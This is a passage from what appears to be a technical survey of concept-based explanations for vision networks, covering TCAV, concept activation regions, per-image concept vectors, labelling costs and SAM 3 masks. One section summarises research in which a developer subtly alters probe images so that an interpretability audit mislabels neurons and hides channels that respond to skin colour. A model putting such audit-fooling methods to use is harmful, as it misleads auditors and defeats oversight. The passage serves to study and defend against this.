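One way to test whether a network relies on a concept is to apply TCAV's sensitivity measure to concept vectors learned from masks. Schwalbe left this to future work in the size study. Her thesis also describes sets of readable rules that take concept outputs as input and closely reproduce a network's decisions. Close agreement shows that the concepts predict the network's output, but the network could be using something else that occurs alongside them.

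*C-DFF* (2026), a method for comparing driving perception in simulation and reality, starts from the output instead. It finds which pixels carry the evidence needed to change the detector's output and averages their values over each concept's area. If a leg covers ten pixels and their values add up to 6, its importance is 0.6. This tests the effect on the output, but changing a leg's pixels also changes trousers and shoes, so the score can't show that the detector relies on the concept vector's direction.

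A detector that relies on legs might also need a visible head to detect a person. The conclusion about the parked car therefore also needs a direct test, using photographs of pedestrians whose upper bodies are hidden.

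## One concept vector per image: what a single vector hides

The checks on pedestrian detectors used one concept vector for all legs, whatever their surroundings. Net2Vec and TCAV also give each concept a single vector. This assumes that a layer's activations shift in roughly the same direction whenever the concept appears, so that one linear rule can separate images or positions with the concept from those without it.

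The assumption can fail in two ways. A network may split a concept into sub-concepts, for example by representing nearby cars differently from distant ones, and a single vector then hides the difference. Two concepts may also overlap. If a pickup truck produces much the same activations as a car, no rule can separate all the cars from all the trucks.

### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), point out that a network trained to recognise animals need not arrange its activations by stripes. Suppose a layer has two activations, and pictures of tigers lie near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). The next layer can tell the four animals apart with linear rules. But no straight line separates the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows, so a linear probe for "striped" fails even though the striped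 animals form two distinct clusters.

The failure depends on there being only two activations. With a third, a linear rule could divide the four clusters in any way, unless they lay in one plane. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of activations, but they also have many more than four clusters.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore classify by similarity to labelled examples. They usually measure similarity with this function, called a kernel:

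κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ² ‖h − h′‖²)

Here ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the activations of two images, and γ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The concept density at a point is the average similarity to images with the concept minus the average similarity to images without it. With γ = 1 and one example of each animal, a new picture at (0.8, 0.9) has a density of (0.951 + 0.001)/2 − (0.026 + 0.039)/2 ≈ 0.44. The positive value indicates that the picture has stripes, and a picture equally close to the zebra gets the same value.

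A support vector classifier then learns how much weight to give each example and draws the boundary. The side with the concept is called the concept activation region, and it can consist of several separate clusters. Training needs only image-level labels.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. On new examples, the regions predicted the concept more accurately than linear probes did, especially in deep layers. They attribute the larger gap in deep layers to the smaller number of activations there, which makes linear separation harder. In the extreme case, the digit network's last hidden layer has only five activations for ten digits. Linear rules are sometimes good enough, however. In another experiment, on a network that predicts deaths from prostate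 cancer, they used a linear boundary, and it recognised each of five cancer grades with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

They replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. For the birds, this share correlated at 0.86 with the share of images that people had labelled as showing the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. They conclude that their score is more faithful, but it shows only whether the concept can be decoded from the chosen layer. Unlike TCAV, it does not measure how sensitive the output is to the concept.

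*Concept Activation Regions* also gives a way to restore this connection. The direction in which the density rises fastest at an image's position can serve as a concept vector for that image alone. Taking its dot product with the gradient of the class score gives a sensitivity, as in TCAV.

The flexibility has drawbacks. It can require more examples. In the digit experiments, accuracy improved until each set had about 200 examples, whereas TCAV gave a plausible result for dumbbells with 30 pictures. The density calculation also compares each new image with every example, so larger sets require more computation. A flexible boundary can also fit its examples too closely. One kernel classified all the training digits correctly but did worse on new digits than the kernel above.

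Mikriukov and colleagues object that a region still needs a clear boundary, which doesn't exist if cars and trucks overlap. This objection is slightly unfair, since Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that the concept be mostly present in its region. Crabbé and van der Schaar also measure how much two regions overlap, by dividing the number of images in both by the number in at least one. But that measure doesn't show which cars resemble trucks, or why.

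In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also describe concepts as regions, this time in DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. They propose that each patch's activations are a sum of mixtures of a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Concepts would then be convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points. They present this as a view to explore, so it is more a reason to doubt that a concept is a single direction than an established replacement for that idea.

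### Fitting a vector to one image

Mikriukov and colleagues keep Net2Vec's loss and its single weight per channel, but fit the weights to one image and one concept's mask. A photograph of a person on a horse therefore gets two vectors, one for each concept. They call each vector a local concept embedding.

Repeating this for every image produces a cloud of vectors for each concept. To find groups in the cloud, the researchers use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until they form one tree. Cutting the tree divides the vectors into clusters. The average of a cluster's vectors is a concept vector for a possible sub-concept, and a researcher can use it to outline that sub-concept in new images.

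Training on small random groups of images would take less work to analyse, but it would average out rare variants. If 10 of 100 car pictures show distant cars, a random group of ten has less than a one in a million chance of including at least seven of them. Even a single image can mix variants, because the "car" mask covers both the near and distant cars in a street.

The experiments used four classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). ViT, Swin and DETR are transformers or contain one. Mikriukov and colleagues took 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals) from MS COCO, with 3,212 masks in 2,382 images. They also used 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC, a simpler dataset, and 165 photographs of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training.

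### Measuring purity and separation

Purity measures how well clusters match the human labels. It is the fraction of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. If one cluster holds five car vectors and one truck vector, and another holds one car vector and three truck vectors, the purity is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

In each network's best layer, purity ranged from 0.30 (MobileNetV3) to 0.61 (Swin) on COCO, and from 0.38 to 0.72 on PASCAL VOC. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the higher PASCAL VOC values to simpler images and annotations. Part of the difference may come from PASCAL VOC having more clusters, about 24 to 28 compared with 17 to 21 for COCO. Smaller clusters are more easily pure, and purity reaches 1 when every vector has its own cluster.

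Separation is the smallest distance between a concept's vectors and those of other concepts, divided by the average distance between the concept's own vectors. If the vectors lie on a line, with cars at 0, 1 and 2 and trucks at 3 and 6, the closest car and truck are 1 apart and the cars are on average 4/3 apart, so the separation of "car" is 0.75. A version for two concepts divides instead by the largest distance between any two of their vectors, which here is 6, giving about 0.17.

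Because separation uses the closest pair, one unusual image can change it greatly. For example, adding a truck at 2.1 lowers the separation of "car" from 0.75 to 0.075. Concepts with many images are also more likely to have a close neighbour.

The researchers also report a less fragile measure of overlap, the share of a concept's vectors that are closer to another concept than to any other vector of their own concept. Among the original five vectors, this is true of the truck at 3 but not the truck at 6 or any of the cars, so the overlap is one half for trucks and zero for cars.

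### How well the vectors reproduce the masks

The table gives the average IoU on COCO for one deep layer of each network. "Cluster average" and "overall average" are averages of the vectors fitted to single images.

| Network | Vector fitted to the same image | Cluster average | Overall average | Net2Vec | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
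| MobileNetV3 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| ViT | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Swin | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Each score in the first column is measured on the same image and mask that the vector was fitted to, so the scores are an upper limit and not a fair comparison with Net2Vec. They can also be high even if the network does not represent the concept. ViT has 768 channels but only 14 × 14 = 196 positions per image, so some combination of channels can reproduce almost any mask at that resolution.

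In DETR, the IoU fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 between the layer in the table and the last layer tested, while purity fell from 0.48 to 0.22. The vectors still reproduced their own masks almost as well, but they no longer grouped by concept. Their clustering is therefore better evidence about the network than how well each one fits its mask.

Mikriukov and colleagues describe the cluster averages as consistently comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better. This is true of most layers they compared, but Net2Vec was ahead by 0.05 to 0.10 in the last layers of DETR, ViT and Swin. The comparison may also favor the cluster averages, because the researchers report the "best matching" one, while Net2Vec has a single vector per concept. The overall average did much worse than Net2Vec in every row of the table. That is consistent with concepts having several variants, but averaging vectors fitted to different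 backgrounds could have the same effect.

### When fitting fails

Training sometimes produced a vector with an IoU of 0. In a test with 950 COCO masks, this happened for about 5 per cent of masks or fewer in most layers, but for 22 per cent in one YOLOv5 layer and 97 per cent in the earliest Swin layer tested. Swin initially processes the image in separate windows, which may explain why no single set of weights works across a whole object in that layer.

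Some failures come from the procedure itself. To save computing time, the researchers resized masks to 100 × 100 pixels, and a very small mask can disappear at that size. They call the improvement at 200 × 200 marginal, but in one Swin layer the larger size reduced failures from 48 to 8 per cent. The starting weights also affect the failure rate. In one DETR layer, 97 per cent of the vectors failed when all weights started at one, compared with 1 per cent when they started at zero.

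Mikriukov and colleagues also name labelling errors and unusual examples of a concept as causes. Small masks fail more often, so the clusters may describe distant objects less reliably than near ones.

### Sub-concepts, confusions and outliers

In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they formed only the near and middle-distance clusters. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers learned from photographs of single objects and their deep activation maps are too coarse for distant cars. The researchers chose by hand where to cut the clustering trees, so the number of clusters depends partly on their choice. The clusters are compatible with Schwalbe's finding that vectors for near and distant body parts are similar, since two groups of vectors can share a large component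 and still differ.

The vectors for "person" grouped by distance, pose and activity, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

In all six networks, cars, trucks and buses were poorly separated from one another, as were buses from trains and cats from dogs. Separation was between 0.04 and 0.12 for "truck" and between 0.36 and 0.78 for "zebra". Capybaras scored between 0.35 and 0.74, although DETR's vectors for them sometimes clustered with those for bears, most of which have brown fur in COCO.

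The researchers found two causes for the mixed clusters of vehicles. First, the label "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, some of which look like cars or buses. Second, some vehicles had two nearly identical masks, one labelled "car" and the other "truck". Two identical masks on one image produce identical vectors in any network, so this second kind of overlap comes from the labels rather than from the network confusing the two classes.

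To find outliers, the researchers added up each vector's distances to all the others for the same concept. The most distant vectors included those from a capybara mask that contained only the animal's outline, a photograph that showed only a person's hand, and blurred or distorted pictures of cats. Developers could use a list of such outliers to correct masks or collect more examples. Mikriukov and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the networks also make more mistakes on these images or on concepts that overlap.

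### The background in the vector

A vector fitted to one image separates the concept from that image's background, so it depends on both. For a cat on a sofa, the vector may have positive weights for channels that respond to fur and negative weights for channels that respond to sofas. If a dog lies next to the cat, fur no longer distinguishes the cat from its surroundings, and training has to rely on other features. Net2Vec reduces this effect because a single vector has to separate the concept from the backgrounds of all the training images.

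The retrieval experiments show the effect clearly. The vectors closest to that of a cat beside a monitor came from images of other cats beside monitors, and those closest to that of a person with a surfboard came from other scenes of surfing and water sports. Three networks separated "boat" and "elephant" poorly, which the researchers attribute to watery surroundings.

Mikriukov and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful because it can reveal a network's reliance on context. But it also makes the sub-concepts harder to interpret. A cluster of tennis players may reflect how the network represents people in a tennis pose, or it may reflect the court. A cluster of distant cars is ambiguous in the same way, since a distant car appears against a whole street while a near one may fill most of the picture.

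The vectors can also change when the picture looks almost the same. The researchers replaced 1 per cent of an image's pixels with black or white, fitted a new vector and compared it with the old one. They describe the correlations as around or above 0.6, but the average was 0.40 in the DETR layer used for many of their illustrations. A single vector from that layer is therefore weak evidence about an image, though a cluster of many similar vectors is stronger evidence.

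One remedy they suggest is to paste the same object onto many random backgrounds and fit a single vector to all the resulting images. This would keep the differences between objects and remove much of the context. But it would take more computing time, and the artificial images might not resemble anything the network was trained on.

### What this means for the labels

Labeling vans, pickups and semi-trailers as "truck" treats them as one concept, so Net2Vec looks for one vector that fits them all. The network may represent each kind of truck well even when that vector's IoU is low. The vector may also miss a rare kind without lowering the average IoU much. An auditor who cares about distant cars would do better to label them separately from other cars, or at least to report their scores separately.

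Fitting a vector to each image can show where the labels need this kind of division and reveal broken or contradictory masks. But it still needs a mask for every concept in every image, including images that later turn out to belong to the same cluster. COCO and PASCAL VOC already had masks, but somebody had to outline the capybaras by hand in 165 photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues mention automatic labelling as a possible solution, but warn that it may make the explanations worse.

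## What the need for labels costs

Outlining the capybaras in Mikriukov and colleagues' 165 photographs would have taken only roughly three and a half hours at the speed of the crowd workers who labelled MS COCO, about 79 seconds per outline. The work becomes expensive when a test needs many concepts. Even with enough money, some concepts have no outline to draw, the results depend on which images people labelled, and a test can't reveal a cue that nobody thought of.

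### Hours of work

The figure of 79 seconds comes from *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which reports more than 22 worker hours per 1,000 masks. It covers only the drawing. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) adds 29 seconds per object for deciding which categories an image contains and 14 seconds for marking where each object is. Image-level labels are much quicker. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) puts a yes-or-no answer at one second per class and reports a measured time of 2.4 seconds for a click on an object.

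A study of 100 concepts with 100 images each needs 10,000 labels. If each image shows one example of its concept, the published times give these totals:

| Label | Time per label | Time for 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 second | 3 hours |
| One click on the object | 2.4 seconds | 7 hours |
| Outline of the object | 79 seconds | 219 hours |
| Outline, including finding the object | 122 seconds | 340 hours |

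Masks take about 79 times as long as image-level labels. Bearman and colleagues report a ratio of 12, with 20 seconds per image for labels and 240 for masks, because their annotators check each image for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes whether or not they also draw masks. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) uses the same figures to calculate that about eight hours of annotation produces image-level labels for 1,464 images or masks for 122.

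The total of three hours assumes one question per image. Checking all 10,000 images for all 100 concepts would require a million answers and take 278 hours, longer than drawing the outlines. TCAV avoids this checking by using random images for comparison. A shared dataset for Network Dissection can't avoid it, because detecting a dog that nobody labelled would count as a false alarm. The COCO team saved time by asking first about groups such as "animal" and only then about cats and dogs. This stage still took about 20,000 worker hours, with eight people checking each image.

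Street scenes take longer to label because they contain more objects. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report that labelling almost every pixel and checking the result took over an hour and a half per image, so their 5,000 finely labelled images took more than 7,500 hours. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96 per cent of the pixels.

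Cordts and colleagues also had annotators draw rough polygons, which took under seven minutes per image. These covered about two thirds of the pixels, and 97 per cent of the covered pixels had the same label as in the fine version. The extra time needed for fine masks evidently goes mostly into edges and small remaining areas. Rough masks may be good enough for testing a deep layer whose maps have only 14 × 14 cells, but probably not for small concepts such as eyes or distant pedestrians.

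Other driving datasets show a similar gap. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) reports 75 minutes for a fine annotation and 7 for a coarse one, based on ten images of each kind. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled whole stretches of street in three dimensions, which took about three hours per 240 video frames, or 45 seconds per frame. This saves time because consecutive frames show the same objects, so it wouldn't help with unrelated photographs.

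A carmaker preparing a safety case can spare 219 hours, which is five or six weeks of one person's time. The time needed for each additional concept probably matters more. Testing a hunch about "wheelchair" takes less than two minutes of labelling with 100 image-level labels, but over two hours with 100 masks. These estimates leave out the time spent training workers and checking their labels. Only about one in three COCO workers passed the training task for drawing outlines, and three to five other workers then judged each mask.

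### Concepts without an outline

Fong and Vedaldi used 1,189 Broden concepts, of which 507 (460 scenes and 47 textures) had no masks. Spending more time drawing masks would help with only some of those 507.

Outlining the bed in a bedroom produces a mask for "bed", not for the scene. Textures are less clear-cut. An annotator could outline a striped shirt, but "striped" describes the pattern across the cloth, not any single pixel, and the outline has no natural edge where the stripes fade.

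Relations are even harder to label, because outlines of a person and a horse show where each one is but not whether the person owns the horse or is afraid of it. A missing helmet can't be outlined because it occupies no pixels. For abstract properties such as "dangerous", people may disagree about whether the label applies to the image, let alone which part to outline.

Even ordinary things can be hard to label. The COCO team left out sky, street and grass because they have no clear boundaries, although the Cityscapes annotators later outlined roads and sky. The COCO team also collected no masks for 11 of its 91 object categories. Among these, mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were too ambiguous, desks were too easily confused with dining tables, and there were too many shoes.

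Annotators don't have to outline a concept to give an image-level label, but they still have to agree on what the concept means. *Microsoft COCO* reports that even expert annotators often disagreed about whether an object was present, partly because they understood the category differently.

In medicine, the annotator also needs training. Sinha and Zhang give the example of a model that grades knee X-rays using concepts such as the space in the joint and bony growths on the thigh bone. A crowd worker can find a dog in a second, but doctors have to learn to read these signs, so the labeling times above don't apply. The same is true of the skin features in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma study.

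### One network, two explanations

Most researchers reuse existing labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how this affects the results. They explained a single ResNet-18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Because the network stayed the same, any change in the explanation had to come from the images, their labels or the fitting.

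Their simplest method predicts the network's output as a weighted sum of the human concept labels for each image. The concepts with the largest weights often differed.

| Scene | Top concepts using ADE20K | Top concepts using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
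| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The Pascal column's explanation of hockey looks strange, probably because Pascal has few suitable pictures or labels, so the method picks whatever happens to correlate with the output. A reader who saw only that column might conclude instead that the network has a bizarre idea of hockey.

Network Dissection's labels also depended on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 channels with both ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 received very different names. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. These channels usually did not count as detecting both concepts, because their scores for the other dataset's concept were below the 0.04 cut-off.

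To test TCAV, researchers trained separate concept vectors on Pascal and ADE20K for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data. The vectors detected their concepts well in both datasets, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was under 0.1. The researchers suspect that this is because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K images.

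The TCAV result is harder to interpret than the other two. A layer with hundreds of channels can have many directions that separate the same images, so two accurate vectors may differ even if the datasets are alike. Training vectors on separate halves of ADE20K would show how much of the difference arises this way. Dissimilar vectors can also give similar TCAV scores, since the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives.

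Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. They admit that this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels. Following their advice may therefore mean paying for new labels.

### Concepts that are harder than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes. They trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts from ResNet-18 features and compared the classifiers' performance with the scene network's. Their measure, normalised average precision, is high when a classifier ranks images that contain the concept above the others, and it corrects for how common the concept is.

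The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for scene classes. On a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation scored between 9.6 per cent ("screen door") and 39.9 per cent ("toilet").

Several weak cues can combine into a strong one, so Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far when they argue that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn. If three independent cues are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. A classifier can also score low on a concept because it has too few labelled images, and some Broden concepts have only a few dozen. Still, a concept that a classifier can barely detect is a poor basis for an explanation,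 whether the network or the data is at fault.

### How many concepts people can use

Broden has over a thousand concepts, and an explanation could include any of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with much shorter lists. Participants marked the concepts they saw in an image, and the interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes. A separate group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

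| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 72% | 61% | 57% | |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Network's class predicted correctly | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but they hardly affected how well people predicted the network's class. None of the lists did much better than the example images.

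The researchers put the upper limit at 32 concepts per explanation. This limit rests mainly on participants' preferences, since 82 per cent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

If 32 concepts are enough, 100 masks for each would take about 70 hours, though somebody would still have to pick the right 32. The study also gives a reason to be careful with the estimate of one second per answer. Bearman and colleagues' annotators wrongly marked a class as absent only 1 per cent of the time, but they were looking for twenty familiar kinds of object. People who had to check 32 concepts in under a minute missed over 40 per cent of those present.

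### Corrupted probe images

Reusing labelled images also requires trusting whoever supplied them. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, imagine an auditor who uses images supplied by the developer to look for channels that respond to skin colour. A developer who wanted to hide such channels could alter the images too slightly for anyone to notice.

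Accidental damage to the probe images has a modest effect on Network Dissection. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, to all the images changed the label of about 6 per cent of the channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is still hard to see, changed about 18 per cent.

Deliberate changes are far more effective. For each channel, an algorithm adjusts the pixels to lower the channel's activation where its current concept appears and raise it where another concept appears. Srivastava and colleagues altered fewer than 10 per cent of the images and limited each change to 4/255 of the pixel range. They changed the labels of 96 per cent of the channels they tested in that layer, and gave 49 per cent a label of their choosing. They changed one channel's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532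 of Broden's 63,296 images.

In VGG16, the attack changed every object, part, scene and material label it was used on, but a smaller share of texture and colour labels. This may be partly because texture and colour labels are more common in early layers, where the attack was weaker overall. These results count any change of label as a success, even a switch to a closely related concept, so the results for attacks that aimed for a chosen label are a better guide to how badly an attacker could mislead an auditor.

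The attacker needs access to the network, which a developer under audit has. Auditors can protect themselves by collecting their own images, as with Brown and Kvinge's attack on TCAV, but then they have to label them too.

### Cues that nobody labelled

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a network recognises cartons. The auditor could sensibly test the concepts "box", "cardboard" and "tape". If all three have high TCAV scores, the network appears to be working as intended.

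Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, the collection used to train most well-known image classifiers, have a watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found that a widely used VGG16 relied on these characters to predict "carton". They used SpRAy, a method that groups heatmaps to find recurring patterns, so they didn't have to suspect watermarks beforehand. The auditor could not have found the watermarks using only the three concepts.

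Once researchers knew that Chinese characters were a cue, testing for it was easy. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, took 998 ImageNet pictures and used a program to paste seven random Chinese characters onto a copy of each. They then measured how well each class output of 20 trained networks separated the marked copies from the originals. Nobody had to label the images by hand, because the program had added the characters.

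Besides "carton", the watermarks strongly affected the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in GoogLeNet up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to the characters. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had a weaker effect, mainly on classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The pictures in each pair differ only in the watermark, so the characters must have caused the change in output, but the test doesn't show how often a watermark changes the final prediction.

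Kim and colleagues' TCAV test of "female" for the class "apron" could not have revealed this response to Chinese characters, even though both networks they used, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, are among the 20 that Bykov and colleagues examined.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the problem under controlled conditions. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it choose the pre-puberty group more than 85 per cent of the time.

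When the researchers included the tag among the concepts, TCAV revealed the fault. When they tested only the clinical concepts, the results for the faulty network did not differ significantly from those for a sound one. This does not show that the results were the same, because a test on a short list of concepts can easily miss a difference. In another network, where the cue was a blurred background, TCAV had trouble detecting it even when they tested for blur.

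They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. With TCAV, it was 3 among participants who had not been warned about possible false cues and 2 among those who had. The warned TCAV group was the only one to reject the classifier, even though some participants who saw heatmaps or influential training images were also warned.

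*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. That may be true of methods that respond to whatever the network uses. But TCAV can reveal an unlabelled cue only indirectly, for example if the cue changes the scores of the labelled concepts.

### The case for human labels

Human labels take a lot of work, but they also have advantages. An auditor who decides to test "hospital tag" has chosen the concept before seeing the results. With an unsupervised method, people name a pattern only after seeing it, which leaves room for wishful thinking. A labelled concept also has a name that other people can use to repeat the test. The auditor can also measure the concept vector's errors by comparing its output with labels on new images.

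These advantages depend on the quality of the images, since a vector for "boat" may partly represent open water. But labels at least let an auditor look for such errors, for instance by adding photographs of boats on trailers.

Adebayo and colleagues found some practical support for concept labels. TCAV, which needs them, was less likely than heatmaps to wrongly suggest that a network relied on a false cue. The heatmaps often highlighted the hospital tag even in networks that ignored it.

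In their 2025 survey, Sinha and Zhang describe the choice of whether to use human labels as a trade-off between trust and scale. Labels give users more control over the concepts and more reason to trust them. Methods without labels scale easily, but Sinha and Zhang consider their results less reliable. Their survey covers models with built-in concepts, where a bad concept directly affects predictions. In a post-hoc test, a bad concept only misleads the person reading the explanation, but that can be serious if the person is approving a medical device.

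The watermark case suggests using an unsupervised method to find the cue and labelled images to measure it. Bykov and colleagues also used labels to repair a DenseNet. They ranked its features by how strongly each responded to the watermark characters, removed the most sensitive ones and retrained the last layer on a different set of photographs. Removing 0.5 per cent of the features greatly reduced the new classifier's response to watermarks, and removing up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on its accuracy.

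## Concept masks made by segmentation models

Outlining one object in each of 10,000 images takes about 219 hours at the speed of COCO's annotators. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a segmentation model that takes 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, or five minutes for all 10,000. At that speed, checking every image for 100 concepts would take about eight hours. If the masks are good enough, labelling time is no longer a reason to avoid Network Dissection or Net2Vec.

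### From a name to a concept vector

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the concept as a short phrase, such as "bicycle wheel".
2. Run the segmentation model with this phrase on unlabelled images. It returns a mask for each match, or nothing.
3. Look at a random sample of the results, including images where the model found nothing, and count the mistakes.
4. Run the same images through the network under test and fit a concept vector to the masks, as in Net2Vec.

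With a segmentation model, a researcher can use photographs like those the network was trained on, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended, instead of relying on a labelled collection such as Broden.

The wording of the phrase affects the masks. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, and people disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. *Toward Robust In-Context Segmentation via Concept Guidance* (2026) automates the search for a good phrase. A vision-language model proposes candidates, a function based on SAM 3 scores them, and the program replaces the best ones with near-synonyms and more specific phrases until one scores high enough. In an audit, this search could change the concept being tested. For example, a search that starts from "pedestrian" might settle on a phrase that gives cleaner masks but leaves out people in wheelchairs.

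The hand check in step 3 can also miss errors that affect small groups. If a person finds no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen results, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. But if only 2 per cent of the images show children, the sample will contain about two such images, and the segmentation model could be missing most children without anyone noticing. The check therefore needs a separate sample for each group that matters to the audit.

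### SAM 3

Meta's earlier Segment Anything models, SAM and SAM 2, outline an object after the user marks it with a click, a box or a rough mask, so somebody has to find every object first. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives the example of an orchard, where SAM 2 needs a box around an apple, while SAM 3 outlines all the ripe apples from a text prompt.

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, accepts a text prompt made of a noun with optional modifiers, such as "yellow school bus". Users can also draw a box around an example in the image and mark it as positive or negative, which helps when the concept is rare or the model misses some objects. In a simulation, three example boxes raised SAM 3's main score by 21.6 points over text alone. The boxes corrected mistakes in the image they were drawn on, so this gain requires a person to look at each image.

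SAM 3 predicts whether a concept is in the image separately from where it is. One part of the model estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image (the presence score). Other parts propose candidate objects and estimate how well each one matches the phrase, assuming the concept is present (the match score). The model multiplies the two scores and returns masks for candidates whose result passes a cut-off, usually 0.5. A candidate with a match score of 0.8 passes if the presence score is 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) but not if it is 0.3 (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24).

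In a test with shorter training runs, this separation made decisions about whether a concept is present more accurate, but made the masks slightly less accurate. This trade-off suits concept analysis because those decisions determine which images count as examples of the concept.

To make the training data, one model proposed phrases for an image and another drew the masks, a job SAM 3 itself later took over. People checked whether each mask was good and whether any object was missing, and corrected the failures. Language models fine-tuned on their decisions later took over part of the checking, which roughly doubled the speed. This process produced 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases. Models produced another 1.4 billion masks without human involvement.

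The data also included phrases for things that are absent from an image but easily confused with something in it. Adding as many as thirty of these phrases per image raised the correlation between SAM 3's presence decisions and the truth from 0.44 to 0.68, again in shorter training runs.

Carion and colleagues tested the model on a new benchmark. In its main part, three people annotated each pair of image and phrase. The main score is the correlation just mentioned (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) multiplied by a measure of how well the masks match on images that contain the concept.

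| | Presence (−1 to 1) | Masks (0 to 100) | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 with AI checkers | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

The best earlier system scored 24.6. SAM 3 may lead partly because its developers built the benchmark as well as the training data. On LVIS, an older dataset with many object categories, SAM 3's mask score was between 48 and 49, compared with 38.5 for the previous best. On COCO, which covers familiar objects, its score for finding boxes was less than a point above that of the next system in the comparison.

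SAM 3's result on a version of the ADE dataset with 847 categories is the most relevant to concept analysis, because ADE supplied many of Broden's labels and these categories are therefore close to the vocabulary of Network Dissection. SAM 3's average IoU with the human labels was only 0.14, though the earlier system it was compared with scored 0.09. On the street classes of Cityscapes, SAM 3 scored 0.65. Rare categories and near-synonyms probably explain much of the gap between the two datasets, because a mask that outlines the right object under a similar name is scored as an error, and it is still an error for a researcher who wants a mask for one particular name.

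### Explanation methods that use machine-made masks

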